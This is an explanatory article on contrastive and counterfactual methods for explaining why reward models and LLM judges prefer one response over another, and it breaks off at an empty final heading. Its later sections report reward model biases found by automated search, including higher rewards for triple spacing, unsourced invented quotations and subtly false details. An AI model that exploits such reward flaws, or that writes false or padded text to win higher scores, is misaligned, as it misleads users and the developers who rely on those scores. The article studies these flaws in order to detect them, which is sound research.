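# Contrastive explanations of pairwise preference judgements by language reward models

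## Preference models and the idea of a contrastive explanation

A preference model takes a prompt and two responses to it and picks the better response. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use preference models in training and evaluation. During training, the language model writes responses, the preference model compares them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to write more responses like the ones the preference model picks. In evaluation, a preference model can replace human readers when thousands of outputs need judging and few people have time to do it.

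In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard procedure, human annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that developers ask for comparisons because qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom have a single correct response, and because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. A developer then fits a model to the comparisons and uses it to judge responses that no annotator has read.

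Most preference models are either reward models or LLM judges. A reward model gives each response a single number, its reward, and prefers the response with the higher number. To build one, a developer usually takes a pretrained language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs one number. An LLM judge is an ordinary language model given written instructions to compare or grade responses. For instance, *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a judge by sampling ten ratings for each response and taking the mean.

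A reward model outputs no reasons. An LLM judge can write some, but nothing guarantees that they match what determined its verdict. The training data do not reveal the reasons for a preference either. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, in which a user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and recent sources are worth checking. The annotator preferred the second answer, which names a different man but is also longer and more cautious. The label records only the choice, so a model fitted to thousands of such labels might learn to favour accuracy, length, caution, or some blend of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that annotators work under time pressure and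 sometimes reward confidence in a wrong answer. Even when a preference model nearly always agrees with its annotators, that agreement does not show what its choices are based on.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models learn from comparisons through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the reward of response A to prompt x. The probability of preferring A to B is then

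P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. A difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

Training fits the rewards to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(d), where d is the reward of the response the annotator preferred minus the reward of the other. The loss is about 0.31 if the preferred response's reward is higher by 1, and about 1.31 if it is lower by 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

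Only differences enter the formula, so a single reward means little on its own. Add the same constant c to the rewards of both responses and the probability becomes

e^(r(x, A) + c) / (e^(r(x, A) + c) + e^(r(x, B) + c)) = e^(r(x, A)) / (e^(r(x, A)) + e^(r(x, B))),

because the factor e^c cancels. Rewards of 2 and 1 express the same preference as rewards of 102 and 101. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, since annotators never compare responses across prompts. Someone who learns only that a response scored 2 therefore cannot tell whether the model rates it as good or bad.

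Bradley-Terry training leaves the level of the scores free, but in practice the level still carries some information, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, with four responses to each prompt, and used each of six reward models to select the top-scoring 30 percent of the whole pool. The selected sets had mean ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. Then they subtracted from every score the model's average score on other responses to the same prompt. This changes no comparison within a prompt, yet the mean rating of the selected set fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and the largest drop was for a model trained on pairwise preferences. An explanation of why a model preferred one response to another for the same prompt can still ignore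 the level, because it needs only the margin, which is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's.

The formula also assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of two to one, and B beats C at two to one, then A must beat C at four to one. More generally, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that a single score per response can reproduce a set of pairwise preferences exactly if and only if their log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. Human preferences may not meet this condition. Those of an LLM judge that reads both responses side by side may not either, since it could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A theorem in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that when the condition fails, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward depends on which responses the developer sampled. Even a good fit does not show that the preferences reflect good values. *Attention-Limited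 Reward Learning* points out that a habitual liking for concise answers or familiar formats fits Bradley-Terry scores perfectly.

### "Why this rather than that?"

The idea of a contrastive explanation comes from philosophy. Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, asked why the same cause can explain an event to one person and not to another. In his example, a drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had one rather than some other country that also suffered a drought. For that, one might cite the failure to store food. People who seem to want an explanation of the same event are often asking different questions, each with its own alternative in mind, which Lipton calls the foil.

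Lipton proposed that an answer to "why this rather than that?" must cite a difference, meaning a cause that is present in the actual case and has no counterpart in the foil. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, but only if Jones did not also have syphilis. Lipton took the pattern from John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares two cases that are alike in everything except one circumstance. He regarded that method as a substitute for a better but impossible experiment, which would compare Smith with himself in a nearby possible world where he never fell ill. An investigator can easily run something very close to this experiment on a preference model by submitting the same pair repeatedly, with one response slightly altered, and looking for the versions that reverse the choice.

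A remaining difficulty is that fact and foil seldom differ in a single cause, as Lipton conceded, and two responses to one prompt may differ in dozens of ways at once. The experiment isolates the effect of one difference only to the extent that the alteration changes nothing else.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews this literature for computer scientists, drawing on more than 250 publications. Miller reports that people rarely ask only why an event happened. They ask why it happened instead of something else they expected, called the foil, which they often leave unstated. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "rather than leave it closed", "rather than the window" or "rather than Michael doing it", and each version needs a different answer. An automatic explainer therefore has the difficult task of working out which foil the user has in mind. A preference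 comparison removes this difficulty because the rejected response is the foil.

Miller also distinguishes the foil, which is a different outcome, from a counterfactual in the causal sense, which is a change to the circumstances that led to the outcome. The word "counterfactual" is often used for both. For a preference model, the foil is "B wins", and a counterfactual is an altered response that makes B win.

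### "If only" and "even if"

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a system returned a given output because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different output if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. In their example, a bank's computer refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank explains that an income of £45,000 would have brought an offer. Ideally the explanation gives the smallest change that changes the output, though they think several different counterfactuals often help more than the single closest one.

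Their purpose was partly legal. European data protection law had started a debate over whether people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and their aim was to give a refused applicant something to understand, contest or act on without knowing machine learning. Nobody needs to appeal a reward model's verdict, so for preference models these explanations are useful for inspection rather than recourse. For inspection, it is important that a counterfactual describes what the system's output depends on, even when the dependence makes no sense. In their example, a woman might trust a man because he is a Capricorn, and "if he had not been a Capricorn, she would not have trusted him" would correctly explain her belief.

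Suppose the bank tells the same applicant: "Even if you had asked for a slightly lower amount, you would still have been refused." This is a semifactual explanation, in which the input changes but the outcome does not. Kenny and Keane (2020) use almost the same sentence in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*. They produced semifactuals for an image classifier by altering a picture step by step and stopping before the classification changed. The applicant now knows that income made the difference and that a slightly smaller request would not have helped.

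The value of a semifactual depends on the size of the change. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, note that a good counterfactual usually makes the smallest change that alters the outcome, while a good semifactual often makes the largest change that does not. If an application would still be refused for a tenth of the sum, that is strong evidence that the amount was not the main factor, but knowing only that it would be refused for one pound less is almost no evidence of this. Similarly, if a small rewrite leaves a preference model's choice unchanged, the attribute it changed may still matter.

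Psychologists have tested how the two forms affect people's judgements. In *Semifactual "even if" thinking*, McCloy and Byrne (2002) used stories such as one in which Philip chooses a chocolate ice-cream sundae and has an allergic reaction. People who thought "if only he had not chosen it, he would not have had the reaction" judged the choice more causally related to the outcome, while those who thought "even if he had not chosen it, he would still have had the reaction" judged it less so. This predicts that people reading such explanations will see a change as a reason if it flips the outcome and as irrelevant if it does not, but it guarantees nothing about the machine being explained. Kenny and Keane also warn that semifactuals can make a prediction seem incontestable.

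### From rewards to choices

Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), applied the approach to learned rewards, though outside language. They worked in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by collecting reward. They explained a reward function by showing two courses of action from the same starting point, with the average reward of each. If a car earns +4 for driving straight and +2 for swerving, a user can guess that the function penalises swerving. They tested the method in a simulated burning building where a player rescues people and fights the fire. A search algorithm generated the contrasting courses of action, and a small neural network, standing in for a human, was trained on 800 of the pairs and then predicted rewards for new ones. It did far better with pairs from the search algorithm than with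 random pairs, but its predictions never correlated with the true rewards above 0.60. The pairs were most informative when the search put a high weight on a large difference in reward. The study shows that such contrasts carry usable information, but it covered only one reward function and one environment, and it had no human subjects to test whether people can use that information.

Wehner and colleagues had to show their user raw rewards, which are hard to interpret for a language reward model because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by explaining the model's choice between two responses instead of its scores. This choice is a two-way classification, like the bank's "accept" or "refuse". The boundary between the two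 answers lies where the margin is zero, and an altered response either crosses it or does not. The older definitions require only such a boundary, so they carry over directly, and Jiang and colleagues restate them formally as sets of perturbed responses.

Suppose that, for the earlier South African question, a reward model prefers the long answer about Ramaphosa to "Jacob Zuma". If it still does after the caveats and the advice to check recent sources are deleted, the deletion is a semifactual, and caution was probably not decisive. Now suppose the deleted text is restored and Zuma's name replaces Ramaphosa's in the long answer, so that both responses contain the same error. If the model still prefers the long answer, the correct name was not necessary for its preference.

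Explanations like these are local, meaning that they account for one decision through the model's behaviour on similar inputs. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a range of inputs, for example that it tends to favour long answers. Generalising from local explanations to a global one takes care, because the model's preference on the next pair may depend on something else entirely. Jiang and colleagues generalised by counting flips over many comparisons, and found that the results depended on the dataset as well as on the model. A count of flips is also cruder than an average causal effect, which requires assumptions about what each rewrite changed.

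The method treats the preference model as a black box. It needs only the ability to submit text and read the result, so it works on a commercial LLM judge whose weights are not public. Other methods, such as gradient saliency, need access to the weights. Gradient saliency uses the network's derivatives to estimate how strongly each part of an input affects the output. A counterfactual identifies something the choice depends on, but it doesn't show how the network computes that choice. Two models might change their preference on exactly the same rewrites while computing it in quite different ways.

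## How perturbed responses explain one preference

To explain one preference, Jiang and colleagues start from a prompt x with a chosen response A and a rejected response B. Another language model, the rewriter, produces altered versions of both responses, changing one attribute at a time. It makes A worse and B better, because those changes should narrow the gap between their scores and perhaps reverse the preference. Improving A or worsening B would usually widen the gap.

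"Worse" and "better" are relative to the reward model's preference. If the model preferred the response that human annotators had rejected, the rewriter still has to make that response worse. Jiang and colleagues examined such mistaken preferences separately and found no clear difference in how often the rewrites produced flips and non-flips.

The reward model then compares each worsened version A′ with the original B, and each improved version B′ with the original A. The result determines which of four sets the rewrite belongs to.

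| | Counterfactual (preference flips) | Semifactual (preference stays) |
|---|---|---|
| Worsened chosen response A′ | r(x, A′) < r(x, B) | r(x, A′) ≥ r(x, B) |
| Improved rejected response B′ | r(x, B′) > r(x, A) | r(x, B′) ≤ r(x, A) |

A tie counts as a semifactual, since equal rewards do not reverse a preference. The rewriter finishes its text before the reward model scores it, so a flip is not guaranteed and some sets may be empty. Jiang and colleagues found at least one flip on each side for 80 percent of test comparisons from a dataset about helpfulness, but for 33 percent from HelpSteer2, where responses are much longer.

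A flip on the chosen side means A could not get that much worse in one respect and still win, while a flip on the rejected side means improving B in one respect was enough for B to win. One doesn't predict the other well. When Jiang and colleagues ranked attributes by how often rewriting them caused flips, the rankings for the two sides correlated at only 0.03 to 0.49, where 1 would mean an identical order.

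### A worked example

In this invented example, a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Response A politely explains how to blot the stain, apply diluted dish soap and test a hidden patch first. Response B is "Use a carpet cleaner." The reward model gives A 2.0 and B 0.5, so the margin is 1.5 and the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring A is σ(1.5) = 0.82. The rewriter produces five new versions.

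| Rewrite | Its reward | Rival's reward | Probability that A or A′ wins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A less harmless: adds advice to mix cleaning products that give off toxic gas | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.29 | Flip |
| A less helpful: keeps only the advice to blot | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 | No flip |
| A less polite: opens by calling the user clumsy | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.89 | No flip |
| B more helpful: adds instructions for using the cleaner | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.43 | Flip |
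| B more polite: opens with sympathy about the carpet | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.85 | No flip |

Adding the toxic advice lowers A's reward by 2.4, which is more than the margin, so the model's preference for A depended on A not containing it. But B doesn't contain such advice either, so its absence is not a difference in Lipton's sense. The flip therefore identifies a condition for the preference but doesn't explain why the model preferred A to B. Perturbing B, the rejected response, is more useful here. The model prefers B once it includes instructions, which suggests that it originally rejected B at least partly because B was unhelpful.

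Removing most of A's instructions lowers its reward by 1.1 and its probability of winning from 0.82 to 0.60. Helpfulness therefore contributed to A's lead, but reducing it did not reverse the preference.

The rewriter followed its instructions and made A ruder by adding an insult, which raised A's reward by 0.6. The polite version of B scored 0.2 points lower than the original. Both results suggest that the reward model penalises politeness, at least for this prompt.

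Yet the less helpful and the less polite versions of A both count as semifactuals. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not separate a perturbed response whose reward lies between the two original rewards from one whose reward moved opposite to the intended direction. They also treat the attributes behind counterfactuals as strongly relevant to the preference and those behind semifactuals as weakly relevant. In the example, that rule would class politeness as weakly relevant and hide what may be the model's most worrying behaviour.

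In one case with a real reward model, a user asked about betting on dog fights, and the model chose a response that avoided the question. Its reward for that response rose when the rewriter added disrespectful language and when it added incorrect information. Neither change flipped the preference, so a list of flips would omit both.

The fix is simple for a reward model because its scores are available. A chosen-side semifactual reduces the margin if its reward is lower than A's original reward, and increases the margin if its reward is higher. For a rejected-side semifactual, the comparison is with B's original reward, and the effects are reversed.

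### Why a flip depends on the margin

A rewrite of the chosen response flips the preference only if it lowers the reward by more than the margin. Suppose that making a response vaguer always lowers its reward by 1.0. A margin of 0.5 then becomes −0.5 and the preference flips, while a margin of 2.0 becomes 1.0 and the preference stays the same. The model is equally sensitive to vagueness in both cases, since the log-odds fall by 1, but vagueness would count as relevant only in the first case if the explanation were based on flips.

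*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports rewards for real rewrites, which show that a large change in reward can leave one preference unchanged while a much smaller change flips another. A user asked whether a MacBook has three or four legs. A reward model scored an answer that it has none at 3.609 and an answer that it typically has four at −3.125. Adding a description of the computer's physical structure to the wrong answer raised its reward by 5.734, to 2.609, which closed 85 percent of the gap but did not flip the preference. Another user asked what colour red and blue make, and the two answers were only 1.137 apart. Making the higher-scoring answer less concise and direct lowered its reward by 1.199, or 105 percent of the gap, just enough to flip the preference.

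Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* They tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of generating text. They swapped the responses or added a cue that should not matter, such as a fake citation, and checked whether the verdict changed. In most of the tests, 30 percent of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3 percent of those above 0.9. However, rewriting the better response in an emotional tone, or adding a fake citation to it, flipped even confident verdicts.

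A long list of flips may only mean that the original comparison was close. When the margin is wide, a flip is much better evidence that the model is sensitive to whatever the rewrite changed, but the absence of a flip is weak evidence that it is not.

### Flips or changes in reward

Since the margin has so much influence on flips, an alternative is to record how far each rewrite moves the reward, as He et al. do. They add a behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. The first test succeeds if the reward rises and the second if it falls, whether or not the preference changes. Both tests succeed for the description of the MacBook, although neither produces a flip.

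The weakness of this criterion is that it counts any change in reward, however small. In another of the paper's examples, deleting the final sentence of an answer about waves lowered its reward from 4.625 to 4.312. An incidental effect of the edit could easily cause a change that small, so the size of the change should be reported along with its direction.

Counting flips also misses many sizeable effects. In four of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the typical typed decision model kept its verdict on 19 to 24 percent of prompts while its probability moved by more than 0.10. These shifts were about as common as flips. They note that such shifts matter if the probability serves as a reward in training, because a cue can change the score without ever changing a verdict.

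However, flips are better than changes in reward for comparing models, because a reversed preference has the same meaning for each model. A change of 1.0 may be large for one model and trivial for another. Any transformation that preserves the order of a model's rewards also preserves the flips. For example, multiplying all the rewards by ten would make every change in reward ten times larger but leave the flips the same.

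Jiang and colleagues compare models by their preference flip rates over many comparisons, and rank the attributes within one comparison by reward differences. In one case, two reward models with the same architecture but different training data both preferred a response that declined to reveal who owned a phone number. For the first model, the five rewrites that lowered the reward most all flipped the preference. For the second, only two of the top five did, those for sensitivity (handling of private information) and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model's preference had a more trustworthy basis.

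That conclusion is plausible, but the flips alone don't establish it. Flips also depend on the original margin, so a model with the same sensitivities but a wider margin on this pair would show fewer of them. Dividing the change in reward by the original margin helps to separate sensitivity from margin. In the carpet example, the less harmless version of A closes 160 percent of the margin, the less helpful version closes 73 percent, and the less polite version widens it by 40 percent. The ratio exceeds 100 percent exactly when the preference flips, and multiplying all the rewards by a constant changes neither the ratio nor the flips. The ratio becomes very large when the original margin is close to zero, so it is best read alongside the margin.

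### Explaining an LLM judge

A reward model scores each response separately, so the order of the responses cannot affect the result. An LLM judge usually reads both responses together and returns a verdict, such as "A", "B" or "tie", without computing a reward. Its verdict may depend on which response comes first and may vary when the same request is repeated. An investigator who compares each rewrite only once, in one order, could mistake either effect for an effect of the attribute.

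Evidence about order effects in recent judges is mixed. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many verdicts changed when they swapped the responses, and subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again. For five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the difference was at most 6 verdicts in 100. For two judges from 2024, it was 37 and 21 in 100. All eight typed decision models had a position bias, despite an instruction to ignore the order. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, found that eight LLM judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31.4 percent of the time on average, and the most stable one did so 24.4 percent of the time. These figures include changes that repetition alone might have caused, so they are not directly comparable with Lukassen and colleagues' results.

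The difficulty of the pairs probably explains some of the disagreement. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had judges compare school texts for readability. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 96 percent of the pairs that human ratings placed furthest apart, but on only 66 percent of the closest pairs. This is a problem for contrastive explanations because the rewriter is designed to move the two responses closer together. An order effect that was negligible for the original pair may become large for the rewrites.

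An investigator also cannot measure a judge's position bias once and correct for it everywhere. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts on the readability pairs changed with the order of the texts, it favoured the text shown first 97 percent of the time. When its verdicts on a set of student essays changed with the order, it did so only 3 percent of the time.

The standard solution to position bias is to submit every pair in both orders. If the judge returns probabilities, averaging them removes the bias, since each response appears once in each place. If it returns only verdicts, a response must win in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. This can produce many ties. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), the tie rate for a Claude judge was 32.8 percent. Ties don't necessarily mean that the judge found the responses equally good. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), 905 of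 929 ties of one type from a Qwen judge arose because it picked whichever response came first.

Ties also complicate the four sets. If the original comparison is a tie, there is no chosen response and no preference to explain. If A originally won and A′ ties with B, the definition used for reward models would make A′ a semifactual. Recording the tie as a third outcome is more informative, because it shows that the perturbation removed a clear win. Keeping the verdict from each presentation order also lets a reader see where the tie came from.

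Repeating each comparison deals with the remaining randomness. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI judges compare the same closely matched responses 50 times, in random order. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the majority. Suppose an investigator tests 15 rewrites of one response once each, on a pair with that rate of disagreement, and none of the rewrites has a real effect. About two of them will appear to flip the preference by chance, and the probability of at least one false flip is 89 percent.

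A judge's verdicts can change between identical runs even when its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, is set to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) found that between 0.13 percent and about 10 percent of verdicts changed at that setting, depending on the judge. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95 percent probability.

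If developers use a judge for side-by-side comparisons, the explanation should come from such comparisons too. Asking the judge to grade each response separately would give numerical scores and avoid the order problem, but it would explain a different behaviour. Yagubyan's judges often picked a winner even though their own average grades for the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale.

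With enough repetitions, the share of wins can replace the preference probability, giving a graded measure even when a judge returns only verdicts. Suppose A beats B in 18 of 20 comparisons, ten in each order, and a less harmless A′ beats B in 6 of 20. The majority has flipped, and the share of wins has fallen from 90 to 30 percent, far more than chance would normally produce. This method requires many more evaluations from a judge than from a reward model. For 15 rewrites of each response, a judge needs 620 comparisons at 20 per pair, while a reward model needs 32 scores, including those for the two originals.

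## Choosing the attributes

A contrastive explanation can only name attributes that someone or something proposed. In the carpet example, the explanation could reveal a penalty for politeness because politeness was on the list. If the reward model also favoured numbered steps, which were not on the list, the explanation would not show it. If the rewriter made B more helpful by adding instructions in numbered steps, the explanation might wrongly attribute the effect of the numbering to helpfulness.

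An investigator can write a list of attributes in advance or search for them in the model's behaviour. A list takes little effort and works for any model, but it reflects what its makers expected to matter. A search can find unexpected attributes, but it takes more effort and usually produces a different set for each model.

### A fixed list of fifteen

Jiang and colleagues wanted a general list of attributes for simple conversations. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, the comparisons from their test sets, each with the reward model's two scores, and asked which high-level attributes might have caused the higher score. This produced 27 candidates. Clarity came up most often, followed by relevance, harmlessness and informativeness.

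Jiang and colleagues then grouped similar candidates and checked the result against three datasets that already had attributes for rating responses. The list covers all five attributes in HelpSteer2. UltraFeedback also has honesty and instruction-following. They added honesty under the name "avoid-to-answer" and left out instruction-following because their test data did not focus on it. They departed from OASST2, whose attributes mostly distinguish kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech and violence. Their final list has 15 attributes.

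| Attribute | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Appropriateness | Language style, politeness and any sarcasm |
| Assertiveness | How certain the response sounds, and whether it contains judgements |
| Avoid-to-answer | Whether it avoids giving a direct answer |
| Clarity | Whether it is clear and easy to read |
| Coherence | Whether its contents are self-contained and clear |
| Complexity | The mental effort needed to understand it |
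| Correctness | Whether it is factually correct |
| Engagement | How far its style tries to engage the user |
| Harmlessness | Whether it relates to unsafe, immoral or illegal behaviour |
| Helpfulness | Whether it addresses the points in the question |
| Informativeness | Whether it provides informative knowledge |
| Neutrality | Whether it is free of bias towards certain groups |
| Relevance | Whether its context matches the question's |
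| Sensitivity | Whether it relates to personal, sensitive or private information |
| Verbosity | How many relevant details it has, and whether it is too long |

GPT-4o read two texts and their scores and named plausible reasons for the difference, but did not test its suggestions. The prompt told it that a higher score meant a better response and gave appropriateness, clarity, harmlessness and verbosity as example attributes, all of which are on the final list. The list is therefore a good record of the attributes people and language models expect in a good response. It is much less likely to include strange reasons for a preference, such as extra spaces, which few people would think to check.

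The grouping also lost some distinctions. Empathy, creativity and humour were among the 27 candidates but have no obvious place among the 15. "Avoid-to-answer" is a poor substitute for honesty, because a confident lie still answers the question. None of the 15 covers formatting, such as bold type or bullet points. Jiang and colleagues describe the list as a starting point that users should adapt to their data.

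### When attributes overlap

Several of these attributes are hard to change separately. Clarity and coherence both require a response to be clear. A response that drifts off topic becomes less relevant and less helpful, and adding useful facts makes a response more informative and more helpful.

Human ratings of such attributes can be closely correlated. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports annotators' ratings of more than 21,000 responses on five attributes. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.943, so either one accounts for about 89 percent of the variation in the other. Helpfulness and verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06. The definitions probably explain part of the overlap between helpfulness and correctness. The guidelines describe helpfulness as an overall quality rating and combine correctness with completeness, so a response that leaves out key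 information is likely to lose marks on both.

Even highly correlated attributes can sometimes be changed separately. For example, a rewriter could add a wrong date to a recipe's history without making the recipe less useful. But helpfulness and correctness usually go together in ordinary responses, so a rewriter told only to make a response less helpful may well make it less correct too.

The attributes overlap in the dog-fighting example from Jiang and colleagues. The rewriter revised the rejected response five times, once each to improve its appropriateness, correctness, harmlessness, neutrality and relevance. All five rewrites argued against betting on dog fights, and the reward model scored them all higher than the original. Five attributes therefore appeared to affect the reward, although the rewriter had made essentially the same change each time.

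This undermines any claim that a single attribute drove the choice. The result supports the claim that the model gives a higher reward to responses that oppose betting on dog fights, but not the claim that harmlessness mattered and relevance did not, or the reverse. The same problem also makes a count of relevant attributes misleading, because a list with five near-synonyms for safety will make safety appear to influence the model's rewards more than a list with one.

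To separate two attributes, an investigator can ask for a rewrite that changes only one of them. In the carpet example, the rewriter could add to B that carpet cleaners come as foams, powders and liquids, which is informative but does little to help with the stain. If this raises B's reward as much as the instructions did, the model may be rewarding information, or simply length, rather than help.

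Verbosity has a different problem: the two parts of its definition can conflict. A rewriter could improve a response's verbosity by adding relevant details or by cutting unnecessary words. Suppose a model strongly favours long responses, and the rewriter lengthens half of the rejected responses and shortens the other half. If every lengthened response wins and every shortened one loses, the preference flip rate for verbosity is 50 percent. This looks like moderate sensitivity to verbosity, although the model's choice depends entirely on length. Splitting verbosity into two attributes, "adds relevant detail" and "removes padding", would give flip rates of 100 and 0 percent and make the preference for length visible.

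### The wording defines the change

An attribute's name affects the reward model's score only through the text that the rewriter produces from the name and its definition, so their wording determines what the experiment tests. For example, "more helpful" could lead to quite different changes to response B, "Use a carpet cleaner."

| Definition of "more helpful" | Possible rewrite of B | What a flip would show |
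|---|---|---|
| Addresses the points in the question | Adds that the cleaner will remove red wine | B lost partly because it never mentioned the wine |
| Has higher overall quality | Replaces B with a full answer, including blotting and a safety warning | A much better answer beats A |
| Explains how to use the cleaner | Adds instructions to spray, wait and blot | B lost partly because it lacked instructions |
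| Offers further help | Asks what the carpet is made of | An offer of help is enough to win |

Jiang and colleagues use a definition like the first, while the HelpSteer2 guidelines are closer to the second. The second is the least useful for an explanation, because the reward model will usually prefer a better answer, and we can't tell from the flip in preference which improvement mattered.

A broad attribute may also become narrow in practice. When Jiang and colleagues asked for less appropriate versions of responses such as "What do you mean?", the rewriter often just inserted "the hell". The appropriateness results on those prompts therefore largely reflected the effect of one rude phrase, which Jiang and colleagues then tested separately.

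### Searching for attributes

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, let a language model propose the attributes and then test and refine them. They were looking for biases, meaning attributes that a reward model favours and people would not want. They used an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of people.

To test an attribute, they compare pairs of responses that differ mainly in whether they have it. For an attribute T, they calculate

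R(T) = the average of r(x, response with T) − r(x, response without T),

J(T) = the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the response with T, counting ties as half.

T is a bias if R(T) is above 0 and J(T) is below 0.5. R(T) measures changes in reward rather than flips, so it does not depend on the margin between two competing responses.

The search covers one topic at a time, such as requests for a how-to guide, because a model's preferences may vary between topics. When Wang and colleagues tested the reward model Skywork-V2-8B, turning text into a list changed the reward by only 0.02 on average across a broad mixture of prompts, but raised it by 2.30 on how-to questions.

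For each topic, six language models of different sizes write responses to a set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another language model then reads several responses to the same prompt, with their scores, and proposes features that might distinguish the high-scoring ones. To encourage it to propose undesirable features, Wang and colleagues reverse the scores, so the responses with the highest rewards appear to be the worst. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, ask GPT-4o to explain why the higher-scoring response is better. Wang and colleagues also avoid mentioning reward model biases, since this might lead the language model to repeat those it had read about.

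A language model then groups proposals with similar meanings and keeps one from each group, which gives 64 initial candidates. The search improves them over several rounds, in a process modelled on evolution:

1. A rewriter adds each attribute to a sample of responses, and the reward model scores the results.
2. The search discards some of the candidates that raise the reward least. The judge compares the rest with the originals, and the search discards some of those that the judge prefers most often.
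3. From what remains, it keeps the candidates closest to the Pareto frontier. A candidate is on this frontier if no other candidate does better on one measure without doing worse on the other.
4. A language model writes four variations of each surviving attribute, and these join the survivors in the next round.

After the last round, Wang and colleagues test the remaining candidates on new prompts, using three rewriters instead of one. They keep the attributes with a statistically significant effect on both the reward model and the judge, after correcting for the number of candidates. Finally, they manually remove duplicates and attributes that people would not find undesirable.

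### What the search found

At the time, Skywork-V2-8B ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The search produced 17 candidate biases, from 7 of the 20 topics. Wang and colleagues then tested all 17 on prompts not used in the search, with a stricter threshold for significance. Ten had a significant effect on both the reward model and the judge, three only on the reward model, two only on the judge, and two on neither. For example, ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9, but the judge had no preference either way.

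The ten attributes include claiming to learn continuously from conversations, opening with a disclaimer about being an objective AI, and responding to a request for help with unethical behaviour by describing the mistakes that usually get people caught. Another is putting three spaces between words, which the search found in several steps among questions about politics.

| Round | Attribute | Reward difference | Judge win rate |
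|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than usual from one word to the next | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces instead of one after each word | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The line of attributes began with a single typo in one of the sampled responses. The first two attributes lowered the reward, so a search that kept only attributes with a positive effect would have dropped them and never reached the spacing attribute. They could stay in the search because each filter removes only a limited share of the candidates, and because the judge almost always rejected them, which counts in their favour on the Pareto frontier.

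On the final test, triple spacing raised Skywork-V2-8B's reward by 1.00 to 1.27, depending on the rewriter, while the judge preferred the spaced version only 2 percent of the time. The reward rose only for some kinds of prompt. The effect was clearly positive for 11 of the 20 topics, including conspiracy theories (2.37), and clearly negative for 7, including workplace emails (−3.68).

The search also found that, for questions about plausible but invented events, the reward model favoured responses with a short quotation from a named official or organisation and no citation. In one pair, a user asked whether console and PC players could now play a video game together. The original response was that the assistant could not verify this, and the rewrite attributed the same statement to the game's studio, in quotation marks.

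Wang and colleagues suspected a broader tendency, so they wrote a new attribute by hand for adding specific, subtly false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, while the judge preferred the rewritten response only 15.6 percent of the time. They told the rewriter not to change whether the response refused or complied. Without this instruction, the false details might have turned a refusal into an answer, and the reward might have risen because of the answer rather than the details. An attribute's definition therefore includes what the rewriter must keep the same as well as what it must change.

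### What the search misses

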